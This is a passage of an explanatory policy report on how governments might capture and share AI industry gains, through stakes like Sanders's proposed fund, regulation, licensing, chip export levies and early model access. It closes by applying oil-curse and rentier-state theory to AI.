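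The government would have to sell shares or receive dividends to turn the gain into cash, and Intel suspended its dividend in 2024. No law reserves the money for citizens, and the proceeds of a sale would presumably go into general federal revenue. CBS News reports that it is unclear how officials will measure and track the government's holdings.

Intel's rise is a poor guide to what a stake in a frontier developer would earn. Its shares were cheap in August 2025 because the company was in trouble. OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion, would have to reach $6.25 trillion to match that rise. The government's other stakes cannot show whether Intel was typical, because Intel accounts for most of the roughly $10 billion the government had committed to shareholdings by February, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank cited by CBS News.

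### The sums per person

The table divides each stake among 341 million residents. The last column assumes that the fund pays out 5 per cent of its value each year, the rate in Sanders's bill. A fund cannot hand out the full value once and also make the yearly payments.

| Stake | Value | Per resident, paid once | Per resident, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
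| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $183 | $9 |
| 50% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $426 billion | $1,249 | $62 |
| 50% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $625 billion | $1,833 | $92 |
| 5% of OpenAI ($1.25 trillion) and Anthropic ($1.5 trillion) | $137.5 billion | $403 | $20 |
| 50% of OpenAI ($1.25 trillion) and Anthropic ($1.5 trillion) | $1,375 billion | $4,032 | $202 |
| Sanders's whole fund | $7,000 billion | $20,528 | $1,026 |

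The $852 billion valuation comes from the funding round OpenAI completed in March. The higher figure, $1.25 trillion, is less certain. The Wall Street Journal, in a December report carried as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), gives it as the value set by OpenAI's latest financing. But finanzen.ch, citing the Financial Times, reports that the round was still open on 2 December, after OpenAI had cut its target from at least $1.4 trillion. Some investors thought the company might have to go public at an even lower price.

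The $7 trillion figure comes from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A fund of that size would need a 50% stake in companies worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together make up only about a fifth of that value, so the rest would have to come from chipmakers, cloud-computing businesses and the other companies the bill covers. Without them, Sanders's promised payment of more than $1,000 a year would fall to about $200.

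His office also argues that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would lose in the same proportion as every other shareholder, and the yearly payments would fall too.

These values can change quickly. Exame reported on 1 December that Anthropic's market value was about $1.4 trillion, which made a 5 per cent stake worth about $205 per resident. The Hindustan Times reported that the shares had rallied to 45 per cent above their listing price, which would make the same stake worth about $319 per resident.

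OpenAI does not have the cash to make the yearly payments. A company normally has to pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so to pay the state 5 per cent of the value of its stake, OpenAI would have to pay all its shareholders 5 per cent of theirs. At a valuation of $852 billion, that comes to $42.6 billion a year, more than OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026. OpenAI is also making heavy losses and has committed to spending around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times.

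A fund could instead sell 5 per cent of its remaining shares each year. After 14 years it would have sold about half its original holding, and the yearly payment would keep its value only if the share price rose by a little over 5 per cent a year.

Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". The description fits a government that buys new shares with cash, because the company would use the money to cover its losses. It fits a donated stake less well, because the government would have paid nothing for the shares if they became worthless. Sanders's bill would also forbid using the fund to rescue a failing AI company.

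### How much AI would have to earn

Valuations reflect what investors expect AI to earn. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, instead worked out how productive AI would have to become before the state could fund a large payment to everyone, in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025).

Nayebi's target is $12,000 a year for each American adult, or 11 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. That is roughly $3.2 trillion, about nine times what Sanders's fund would pay out. Nayebi's results depend most on the public capture share, which is the fraction of AI rents that the state collects through taxes, fees or ownership. He counts all income from automated capital as rent, a broader definition than economists usually use.

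The model works as follows:

1. The economy consists of tasks. Machines and software can do 42 per cent of them, a figure based on a World Economic Forum report, and people do the rest.
2. AI makes the automated tasks more productive. Nayebi calls this productivity γ (gamma). A γ of 1 means automation as it was before AI, and 3 means three times as productive. The set of tasks that machines can do stays the same.
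3. The owners of the machines and software earn a share of GDP. With Nayebi's inputs, that share starts at about 14 per cent and grows in proportion to γ^1.52. The exponent is 1 divided by 0.66, his estimate of how easily capital can replace labour.
4. Operating and compliance costs use up a fraction c of that income, and the state takes its capture share, Θ (theta), of what is left.
5. The state can afford the payment once its takings reach 11 per cent of GDP.

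Solving for γ gives the threshold:

γ* = [0.11 ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × 0.14)]^0.66

Nayebi starts with a capture share of 14.5 per cent, an estimate of the federal tax rate US companies actually pay on their profits, and costs of 60 per cent. Before AI improves anything, the state collects 0.145 × 0.40 × 0.14, or about 0.8 per cent of GDP, and it needs about 13.5 times as much. Income from automated capital rises faster than the productivity of automated tasks, so AI would have to make those tasks about 5.6 times as productive (13.5^0.66).

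The threshold falls to 3.2 at a capture share of 33 per cent, and to about 1.6 at full capture, where the state takes everything left after costs. Each doubling of the share cuts the threshold by 37 per cent, because 2^−0.66 is 0.63, so each extra percentage point lowers it by less as the share rises. Each point lowers the threshold by about 0.13 between 14.5 and 33 per cent, but by only about 0.024 between 33 and 100 per cent. Nayebi concludes that a government can get most of the effect without full nationalisation.

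The same calculation can be applied to the stakes proposed in 2026. If companies pay 14.5 per cent of their profits in tax, a 5 per cent stake in the remaining 85.5 per cent adds 4.3 points. This raises the state's share to 18.8 per cent and lowers the threshold from 5.6 to about 4.7. A 50 per cent stake raises the share to about 57 per cent and lowers the threshold to about 2.3. Both results assume that the state holds a stake in every business that earns money from AI, including the customers that use it to cut costs. A gift of shares from only OpenAI and a few rivals would raise the state's share much less.

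At any given level of AI productivity, each extra percentage point of capture raises the same amount of money if companies keep investing as before. The early gains are larger only in how much sooner they make the payment affordable.

### Weak points in the model

The 5.6 threshold cannot be right even under the model's own assumptions. At 14.5 per cent capture and 60 per cent costs, the state receives 5.8 cents of every dollar that automated capital earns. For the state to raise 11 per cent of GDP this way, automated capital would have to earn 190 per cent of GDP, which is impossible because its income is part of GDP. So at that capture share, no improvement in AI would pay for the transfer. The next table repeats this calculation for other capture shares.

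| Public capture share | Threshold from the formula | Income that automated capital would need |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% of GDP |
| 27.5% | 3.6 | 100% of GDP |
| 33% | 3.2 | 83% of GDP |
| 50% | 2.5 | 55% of GDP |
| 100% | 1.6 | 27.5% of GDP |

Below 27.5 per cent capture, no level of AI could fund the payment. At 33 per cent, which Nayebi presents as a sensible aim, wages would have to fall to about a sixth of GDP. This supports his argument that capture matters more than technical progress, but undermines his claim that a moderate share could fund a payment this large. A smaller payment of 5 per cent of GDP would require automated capital to earn 38 per cent of GDP at one-third capture, which is at least imaginable.

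Nayebi's equation for total output also implies that better AI can make a country poorer. With three units of capital and one of labour, doubling γ cuts output from about 2.8 units to 1.3, because a higher γ has the same effect as adding automated tasks, which spreads the same machines more thinly. The more usual approach, in which better AI makes each machine more productive, would reduce capital's share of income when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Nayebi rejected it because it makes capable AI look less important. The thresholds are best read as describing how his formula responds to its inputs, and they are weak evidence of how good AI has to be.

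The model also assumes that people save and invest 22 per cent of output whatever the state takes, so a higher capture share never reduces investment. In practice, investors who expect to keep less will probably build fewer data centres or build them in another country. In an appendix, households choose how much to save, but the return on their savings is untaxed, so capture still doesn't affect their choice.

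Raising the state's share of AI income from 14.5 to 33 per cent would multiply its takings by 2.3 if that income stayed the same, and the state would still come out ahead unless the income fell by more than 56 per cent. If the state took all of the income, private owners would have no reason to invest, and the state would have to pay for every data centre itself. Nayebi accepts that his model does not identify the best tax rate, and he warns that a levy that drives companies away may raise the official rate without raising revenue.

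Nayebi's international comparison mixes two kinds of tax rate. For the United States he uses the 14.5 per cent that companies actually pay, which gives a threshold of 5.6. For Sweden he uses the official rate of 20.6 per cent, which ignores deductions and avoidance, and gets 4.4. The official US federal rate of 21 per cent would also give a threshold of about 4.4. Official rates can also understate what a state receives. The United Arab Emirates has a corporate tax of only 9 per cent and therefore the highest threshold in the comparison, 7.7, but Abu Dhabi's state investment funds also collect returns on the companies they own.

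If there are only a few AI companies, they can charge more and earn bigger profits, which gives the state more to tax. Nayebi finds that this lowers the threshold, though he stresses that the result is about public revenue and is not an argument for monopoly. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is not, because his formula applies the AI companies' profit margin to the whole of GDP. With the demand response he assumes, a monopolist's profit would equal everything the country produces.

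The cost share is probably the least certain input. Nayebi bases his 60 per cent on outside estimates of OpenAI's margins, and varying it from 50 to 75 per cent moves the first threshold from 4.8 to 7.6. OpenAI's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about twice its revenue, which would leave the state nothing to capture. Much of that spending went into developing future models, so costs should fall relative to revenue if growth slows.

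The state's takings as a share of GDP can still be estimated by multiplying the capture share, the fraction of AI income left after costs, and AI income as a share of GDP. If automated capital earned 20 per cent of a GDP of $29 trillion and costs took 60 per cent of that income, a 14.5 per cent capture share would raise about $340 billion a year, close to $1,000 per resident. A 33 per cent share would raise about $770 billion, or $2,250 per resident, if investment held up.

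Safety rules and other regulation affect state revenue through their effect on costs. If new rules raised costs from 60 to 75 per cent of AI income, the state would need to raise its capture share from 33 to about 53 per cent to collect the same amount.

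## Regulation without ownership: who gains when the state only sets the rules

A government that owns no shares in an AI company and levies no special tax on it can still change who benefits from the company's work. A price ceiling leaves money with customers, while a cap on the number of sellers leaves it with the remaining sellers. Other rules bring in fees or give officials access to a model before anyone else. Officials may not intend these transfers, since they write most AI rules for safety or security.

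### Price rules and the customers of a monopoly

Where one company owns the only power lines or gas pipes in an area, a public commission in most US states sets its prices. The commission adds up the company's running costs and allows a fixed rate of return on the assets it uses to serve customers:

allowed revenue = running costs + (allowed rate of return × value of the assets)

If a regulator allows a company an 8 per cent return on assets of $2 billion, and its running costs are $600 million a year, the company can collect up to $760 million a year. If it could have collected $1 billion without the rule, its customers keep $240 million. The Treasury loses the tax on the profits the company no longer makes.

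In 1942 the Federal Power Commission, which regulated gas sold across state lines, applied this method to the Hope Natural Gas Company of West Virginia. It allowed a return of 6.5 per cent on about $33.7 million of assets and ordered Hope to cut its charges by at least $3.6 million a year. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 1944, reasoning that a regulator must leave a company enough income to attract capital. Hope sold most of its gas to distributors, several of them its own sister companies, so households gained only if the distributors passed on the saving.

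A regulator that applied the formula to OpenAI today would raise the company's prices. OpenAI spends roughly twice what it takes in, so its revenue would have to double to cover all its costs. The regulator could leave out the cost of developing future models, but investors would then have little reason to pay for them.

The large profits in AI now come from chips. In a stock-exchange filing, Nvidia (2026) reported operating income of $63.7 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July. If a regulator had limited that income to an annual return of 10 per cent on all $320 billion of Nvidia's assets, or $8 billion for the quarter, customers would have paid about $56 billion less, a price cut of 58 per cent.

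Most of that saving would have gone to other large companies, because the biggest cloud providers account for about half of Nvidia's sales. Whether people who use chatbots paid less would depend on how hard the cloud providers and AI developers competed. The government would have lost about $9 billion in tax for the quarter at Nvidia's effective rate of 16.5 per cent, less any extra tax the buyers paid. At that price, Nvidia would probably also have received more orders than it could fill, so someone would have had to decide which customers to supply.

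Rate regulation gives a company a reason to own too many assets, because its allowed profit grows with them, as the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962. An AI developer under such a rule might build data centres it did not need.

Utilities must also usually serve every customer in their area on published terms. Placing the same duty on an AI developer would help small firms that build products on its models, since the developer could not refuse them or favour its own products. But it would conflict with US officials' request in June 2026 that OpenAI supply a new model only to vetted customers.

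### What a licence is worth

Suppose four companies sell AI subscriptions, and serving a customer costs each of them $100 a year. Nobody buys at $400 a year, and every $10 off the price brings in another million customers. Each company chooses how many customers to supply, taking its rivals' numbers as given, which is a standard way to model a market with few sellers. The result is 24 million customers paying $160 each.

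The government then requires a licence on safety grounds and grants only two. The table compares the results with no fee, a flat fee of $640 million a year per licence, and a fee of $30 a year per customer. The users' gain is the most that customers would have paid minus what they do pay. Gain, profit and revenue are in millions of dollars a year, before ordinary taxes.

| | Four sellers | Two licences, no fee | Two licences, flat fee | Two licences, fee per customer |
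|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $160 | $200 | $200 | $220 |
| Customers | 24 million | 20 million | 20 million | 18 million |
| Users' gain | 2,880 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,620 |
| Profit of the two licensed companies | 720 | 2,000 | 720 | 1,620 |
| Profit of the two excluded companies | 720 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treasury revenue | 0 | 0 | 1,280 | 540 |
| Total | 4,320 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,780 |

Without a fee, users lose $880 million a year. Each licensed company gains $640 million and each excluded one loses $360 million. The remaining $320 million goes to no one, because four million people who would have paid more than the service costs to provide no longer buy it.

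The flat fee takes all of the licensed companies' gain. It does not push the price up further, because a company owes the same amount however many customers it serves. The $1,280 million could compensate users for their loss, but not the excluded companies as well. An auction might bring in more, since a licence earns its holder $1,000 million a year, though four companies bidding for two licences could easily collude. The fee per customer raises much less, and the companies pass $20 of the $30 on to their customers.

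The example leaves out the harm the licence is meant to prevent. If the two excluded companies would have caused more than $320 million of harm a year, the country as a whole is better off without them. It also leaves out training costs. Two companies that each train a model spend less than four, and in frontier AI that saving could easily exceed $320 million, although users would have fewer products to choose from and perhaps slower progress.

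Each licensed company has $640 million a year at stake in the rule, while each of the original customers loses about $37 on average. The economist George Stigler used this kind of imbalance to explain regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A few companies with a lot to gain will organise and lobby, but millions of customers who each lose little will not. Economists now call the result regulatory capture.

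Stigler pointed to the US airline industry, where the Civil Aeronautics Board had not licensed a single new long-distance carrier since its creation in 1938. His theory does not explain why Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978 over the objections of most of the big airlines.

A safety rule can protect incumbents even if it does not limit the number of companies. If compliance costs every developer $50 million a year, OpenAI pays 0.14 per cent of its expected 2026 revenue, while a company with revenue of $1 billion pays 5 per cent.

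### The levy on chips sold to China

The US government has twice tried to collect a share of what Nvidia and its rival AMD earn from selling AI chips to China. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to Chinese customers. In August it granted some licences, and officials announced that the government would take 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to Fortune (2025). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, presented the deal as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

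The government never turned the 15 per cent into a regulation. According to investingLive's *Nvidia (NVDA) call now*, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors only that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving it, and the company warned that a request for the money could lead to litigation. The legal basis was weak because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications.

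Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips in the following quarter, which would have given the US government $300 million to $750 million. But the Chinese government restricted purchases. A third-party summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call puts H20 sales in that quarter at about $50 million. Even if the deal had covered all of them, the US government's share would have been about $7.5 million, and there seems to be no public record that it received anything.

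The second attempt has a firmer legal basis. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, in return for a 25 per cent share. The following month he turned that share into an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national-security grounds (Jacobs, *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*).

A tariff on imports can work as a levy on exports because the US government requires chips made in Taiwan and bound for China to go through the United States first for testing by an independent laboratory. These chips incur the tariff on arrival and then continue to China. Chips that stay in the country for American data centres are exempt. According to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, this arrangement is less open to legal challenge than the original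 deal.

The tariff has raised little money. Nvidia began to ship a small number of H200s to China after it received licences in February 2026. These sales made up less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government collected at most about $220 million from Nvidia that quarter, or 65 cents per US resident. Nvidia's income tax expense for the same quarter was $11.8 billion.

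Nvidia's shareholders paid the tariff. The company says it could not pass any of it on to its Chinese customers, whose government was also pressing them to buy elsewhere.

The levy could have raised more if the sales had gone ahead. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). The Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, the levy on those sales would have raised a one-off $5.5 billion, or about $16 per resident.

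That money now looks unlikely to arrive. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*. Lau and colleagues describe a bill in Congress that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If the ban covered the H200, it would also end the levy. A levy on restricted goods gives a government a financial reason to approve sales that it would otherwise refuse on security grounds, though the sums from AI chips have probably been too small to matter.

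Export licensing has not protected Nvidia, the incumbent here, in the way Stigler's theory might suggest. Nvidia complains that its exclusion from China's data-centre market has helped competitors build their own base of customers and software developers. The licensing system limits what Nvidia may sell, but not what Chinese chipmakers may sell in its place.

### Early access to new models

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, brings in no money. It gives the government a way to see powerful models early if developers agree. The process in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has four steps:

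1. Security agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations.
2. A developer may ask whether its model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides.
3. If it counts, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

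The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). The administration was divided over the order. In late May it abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft after inviting AI executives to the signing (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

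The order does not authorise any compulsory licence, so officials cannot use it to block a launch. It also creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked during the 30 days would have to rely on some other law.

The state mainly gains time for its agencies to use a new model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before criminals or foreign governments have anything as good. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for cyber defence. If this works, the public benefits from fewer successful attacks, although this gain never appears in a budget.

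The trusted partners benefit too. A security company that has a powerful model a month before its rivals can find the flaws in its customers' systems first and sell the fixes. For that month it is in a similar position to the licensed companies in the example, but it owes no fee. The government helps decide which companies get this advantage, and Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

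Later in June the government went further with GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI limited the model to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch at the government's request, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Altman wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". He had reason to comply, because an export order was then keeping foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and officials could presumably have issued a similar order to OpenAI.

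OpenAI lost sales during the delay and other users had to wait, while the government paid nothing. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and constant consultation around major launches. A request that a company feels unable to refuse works much like a veto, but the government does not have to publish its reasons or meet a deadline, and the company cannot appeal.

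In the White House accord of late September, the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord appears to have no legal force, and public reports mention no payment to the state and no state power over releases. The companies will presumably pay the auditors. If the companies keep their promises, the public may get safer models. The companies may also benefit if the accord persuades Congress that a binding law is unnecessary, which fits Stigler's account of why industries care how the state regulates them.

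### European powers and Chinese steering

The European Union has stronger formal powers over models already on the market than the United States has under its voluntary scheme. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a systemic risk. Developers of models that pose such a risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

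Developers can launch a model without the EU's permission, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to act afterwards. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and tell the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. On OpenAI's forecast revenue of $35 billion for 2026, the largest possible fine would be about $1.05 billion, a little over $2 for each EU resident. Fines that large would be rare, so they could not support public spending.

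The AI Act is more likely to benefit other businesses than to add to the EU budget. Publishers and artists may find it easier to demand payment once they can see roughly what a developer trained on. Companies that build products on a model get information that its developer might otherwise have withheld. The computing threshold spares small developers the most expensive duties, which limits the advantage that fixed costs give to large ones. European users may lose out if developers launch products there late or not at all.

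The Chinese state steers companies in large part through public contracts and state-funded computing power rather than legal penalties. The Cairo Review describes state-owned enterprises expanding their investment in computing and a five-year plan under which the government buys and leases computing services. Money flows from the state to the companies, and those that follow official priorities can expect to get more of it.

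China's chip policy also shifts income between companies. Nvidia says the Chinese government has encouraged customers to buy from domestic competitors and discouraged them from using Nvidia's data-centre products. Chinese chipmakers gain those sales, while Chinese AI developers, who would otherwise choose the chips that suited them best, face higher costs or worse performance. The policy has also deprived the US government of most of the revenue it hoped to get from its own levy.

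The Cairo Review warns that Beijing may steer AI developers too closely. A developer that spends its time satisfying officials could fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power. If that happened, Chinese users would get worse products and the state would have weaker developers to direct.

### Which rules move money

Price regulation can redistribute the most income, but only where profits are large, which in AI today means chips more than chatbots. Fees and revenue shares pay the treasury as long as the sales go ahead, and a foreign government can stop those sales. The June order, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the European powers shift control over models but hardly any money. The accord leaves both control and money with the companies.

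Free licences, the choice of early-access partners and China's allocation of computing power mainly help some companies at the expense of others. A government that intends to limit the number of developers could turn some of that gain into public revenue by charging a flat fee for licences or auctioning them. Charging would be easier when the government first issues the licences, because companies that already hold free ones would have a strong reason to fight it.

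## From the treasury to citizens: when state revenue benefits the public

The American proposals for AI stakes and taxes promise money to residents, but the money would reach the Treasury first. Revenue for the state's institutions and officials doesn't necessarily benefit the people they govern. A government that collects an extra $100 billion from AI companies can cut taxes, improve hospitals or send out cheques, but it can also buy weapons, cover the cost of a badly planned budget or reward its supporters.

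Oil offers the best evidence on who gains when a government takes control of a very profitable industry. Dozens of governments have taken control of their oil industries since the 1950s, and political scientists have had decades to study the results.

### The rentier state argument

Hossein Mahdavy, an Iranian economist, set out the idea in a 1970 essay on his country's development. He defined a rentier state as one that regularly receives large payments from foreigners for something it has, such as oil or a canal. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 book, *The Rentier State*. Luciani drew the line at about 40 per cent of government revenue from oil or other foreign sources. The argument has five steps:

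1. The income goes straight to the government, and few citizens have to work to produce it.
2. The government can then pay for its army, officials and services while taxing people lightly.
3. A government that lives on taxes has to bargain, because people can hide their income, move away or refuse to pay. They pay more readily if they get a say in how the government spends the money.
4. A government with oil income can skip this bargain, and citizens who have paid little in have less reason to check the accounts.
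5. Such a government therefore answers to its citizens less than one that taxes them.

Steps 2 and 4 are the easiest to doubt. A government with oil can keep taxing its citizens, and people who pay no tax can still vote. They may also watch the money closely because they believe the oil belongs to them.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the argument to AI in a 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can vote a government out or overthrow it. If AI and robots could do almost all work more cheaply than people, the first reason would disappear. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and a better school would no longer pay for itself through its pupils' later earnings.

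*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar argument about tax and adds that states rely on citizens to staff their security forces and legal systems. AI could do much of that work too.

Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil needs some workers and eventually runs out, which has given Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries. Neither limit would apply to AI that could replace all labour.

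They also suggest judging how far the curse has advanced by how closely a country's revenue comes to resemble that of Norway or Saudi Arabia. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, whereas corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent in the average rich country in 2022.

The United States is far from that point, because individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Even Sanders's fund, at its claimed value of $7 trillion, would pay out only $350 billion a year, or about 7 per cent of the roughly $5.2 trillion that the federal government collected in 2025. Paying every adult $12,000 a year, Nayebi's target, would cost about $3.2 trillion. If AI income covered all of that, it would make up about 38 per cent of the enlarged federal revenue, close to Luciani's threshold. A payment large enough to change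 most people's lives could therefore also create the dependence that the theory warns about.

Pensioners are a problem for the theory. Most have stopped working, yet Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people, take about a third of the federal budget. Politicians protect these programmes because older people vote. A defender of the theory could reply that pensioners paid in earlier and have working children who want the system to last. Neither would be true for long in an economy that needed no workers.

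AI income also differs from the income Mahdavy described, because much of it comes from customers at home. A government that let its population become poor would shrink the market for its own AI companies. Drago and Laine answer that companies and states could mostly trade with each other in land, energy and computing power, with little need for ordinary consumers. This seems possible, but no existing economy works that way.

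In the discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, one reader also objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways to show anything about institutions. The authors cited the sociologist Miguel Centeno's 1997 study of Latin America, in which income from guano, a fertiliser made of bird droppings, allowed Peru to scrap a tax in 1855, borrow heavily and put off building a modern tax system. Another reader thought economic pressure too slow to matter beside an AI-enabled coup or mass propaganda. The authors replied that these become easier once people have lost their economic role, and that faster AI progress would also make the economic pressure take effect sooner.

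*Position* (2026) recommends taxing the units of text that AI models process, and doing so before governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, because voters have more leverage while the state still needs their taxes. But the tax would make the state more dependent on AI, so it would not restore the bargain in step 3. The paper also wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

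Drago and Laine themselves think a strong democracy can escape the curse. They disagree with their more optimistic critics mainly about whether voting rights would survive if most voters had no economic leverage. Oil states offer a partial test of this question, because oil revenue has made some governments much less dependent on taxpayers, though no oil state has been able to do without its people entirely.

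### What happened when governments took over oil

Political scientists have asked whether oil income makes governments less democratic, and whether state ownership matters beyond the income itself.

In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross traces oil's political harms to the 1970s, when oil prices soared and governments across the developing world took over their oil industries. Before then, oil producers looked much like other countries. He finds that since 1980, oil states in the developing world have been about 50 per cent more likely than others to have autocratic rulers, and more than twice as likely to have civil wars.

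In *The Oil Curse*, a 2012 Carnegie Council talk, Ross imagined two countries with the same income and population. In Industria, which lives on manufacturing, the money starts out with companies and workers, and the government has to persuade or force them to part with some of it. In Petrolia, which lives on oil, the government gets the money first.

Misrule could also cause oil dependence. A dictator who frightens away investors in other industries leaves his country with little but oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in 2011 by comparing each country with its own past, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship. Defenders of the theory that oil produces dictatorship reply that for most of that period foreign companies, not governments, received most of the profits. If the effect began only around 1980, a study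 covering two centuries would tend to miss it.

Falling oil production gives a better test, since it usually depends more on geology than on politics. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 had become more democratic, but democracy was spreading in much of the world for part of this period. Relative to that general trend, the countries' democracy scores had risen by 9 percentage points fifteen years after the peak, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. A war or a botched takeover can also cut production, so the test does not entirely rule out reverse causation.

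The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada stayed democratic through their resource booms, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

Paasha Mahdavi's book *Power Grab* (2020) covers oil ownership in 187 countries over 116 years. It distinguishes governments that took over production from those that nominally owned an oil company but left production to private firms. Contributors to a debate on the book in *Book Review Roundtable*, including Bauerle Danzman, consider this distinction its main advance. There were about 60 takeovers of production between 1900 and 2020.

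Mahdavi (2020) finds in the chapter *NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival* that state takeovers of oil companies raised the share of oil income that reached the state and made leaders and their regimes more likely to stay in power. A longer stay in office benefits the leader, but it benefits the public only if the leader governs well.

In an article for the Institute for Sustainable Energy Policy, he gives two reasons for the higher revenue. A government can tax its own company more heavily than a private one, which may leave. It can also find out the true costs of production more easily, because a private company may exaggerate them to reduce its tax bill. But state companies tend to be less efficient and to produce less over time. Suppose a private industry earns $10 billion a year and the state takes 60 per cent, or $6 billion. If nationalisation raises the state's share to 80 per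 cent, the state receives less than before once the industry's earnings fall below $7.5 billion.

These results are harder to interpret because leaders do not nationalise at random. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, studied 65 producers from 1945 to 2005 and found that oil prices were one predictor of takeovers. If governments tend to act when prices are high, they would probably have gained some of the extra money, and the political security it brings, without nationalising.

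Mahdavi also argues that insecure leaders are more likely to nationalise because they need money quickly. That would push the survival estimate the other way, since such leaders are more likely to fall anyway. He measures insecurity by how long a regime has existed, which John Duffield, another contributor to the *Book Review Roundtable*, calls "a very imperfect proxy". Bauerle Danzman suggests another explanation, that oil companies may refuse to renegotiate with a leader they expect to lose power, leaving nationalisation as his only way to get better terms.

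Mahdavi's detailed case study is Iran. In 1971 the Shah accepted a new tax deal from Western oil companies, then learned that they had offered Arab producers better terms. He took over production in 1973. At first Iran received more than it would have under the old arrangement, but it never gained control over its oil sales abroad. The companies used this to put pressure on Iran's revenue, and the monarchy fell in 1979.

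Nationalisation can also make the money harder to follow. A private company's payments to the government can appear in both the company's and the government's accounts, but a state company can spend oil money before it reaches the budget. In 2014 Nigeria's central bank governor, Lamido Sanusi, said that the national oil company had failed to hand over as much as $20 billion. The president suspended him. An audit later found that the company owed the government at least $1.48 billion, much less than Sanusi had claimed.

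Citizens of oil-rich dictatorships can fare very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, according to the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on the public when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the early 1970s.

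### Norway's fund

Norway already had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and little corruption when it found oil in the 1960s. Its parliament created the oil fund, now called the Government Pension Fund Global, in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996.

The state collects oil income through a 78 per cent tax on oil companies' profits, its own shares in oil and gas fields, and dividends from Equinor, an oil company that is about two-thirds state-owned. By law, all of this net income goes into the fund. The central bank manages the money under rules set by the finance ministry and invests only abroad, mostly in company shares. It generally cannot hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in any one company. Norway has thus converted its oil income into small stakes in thousands of companies worldwide.

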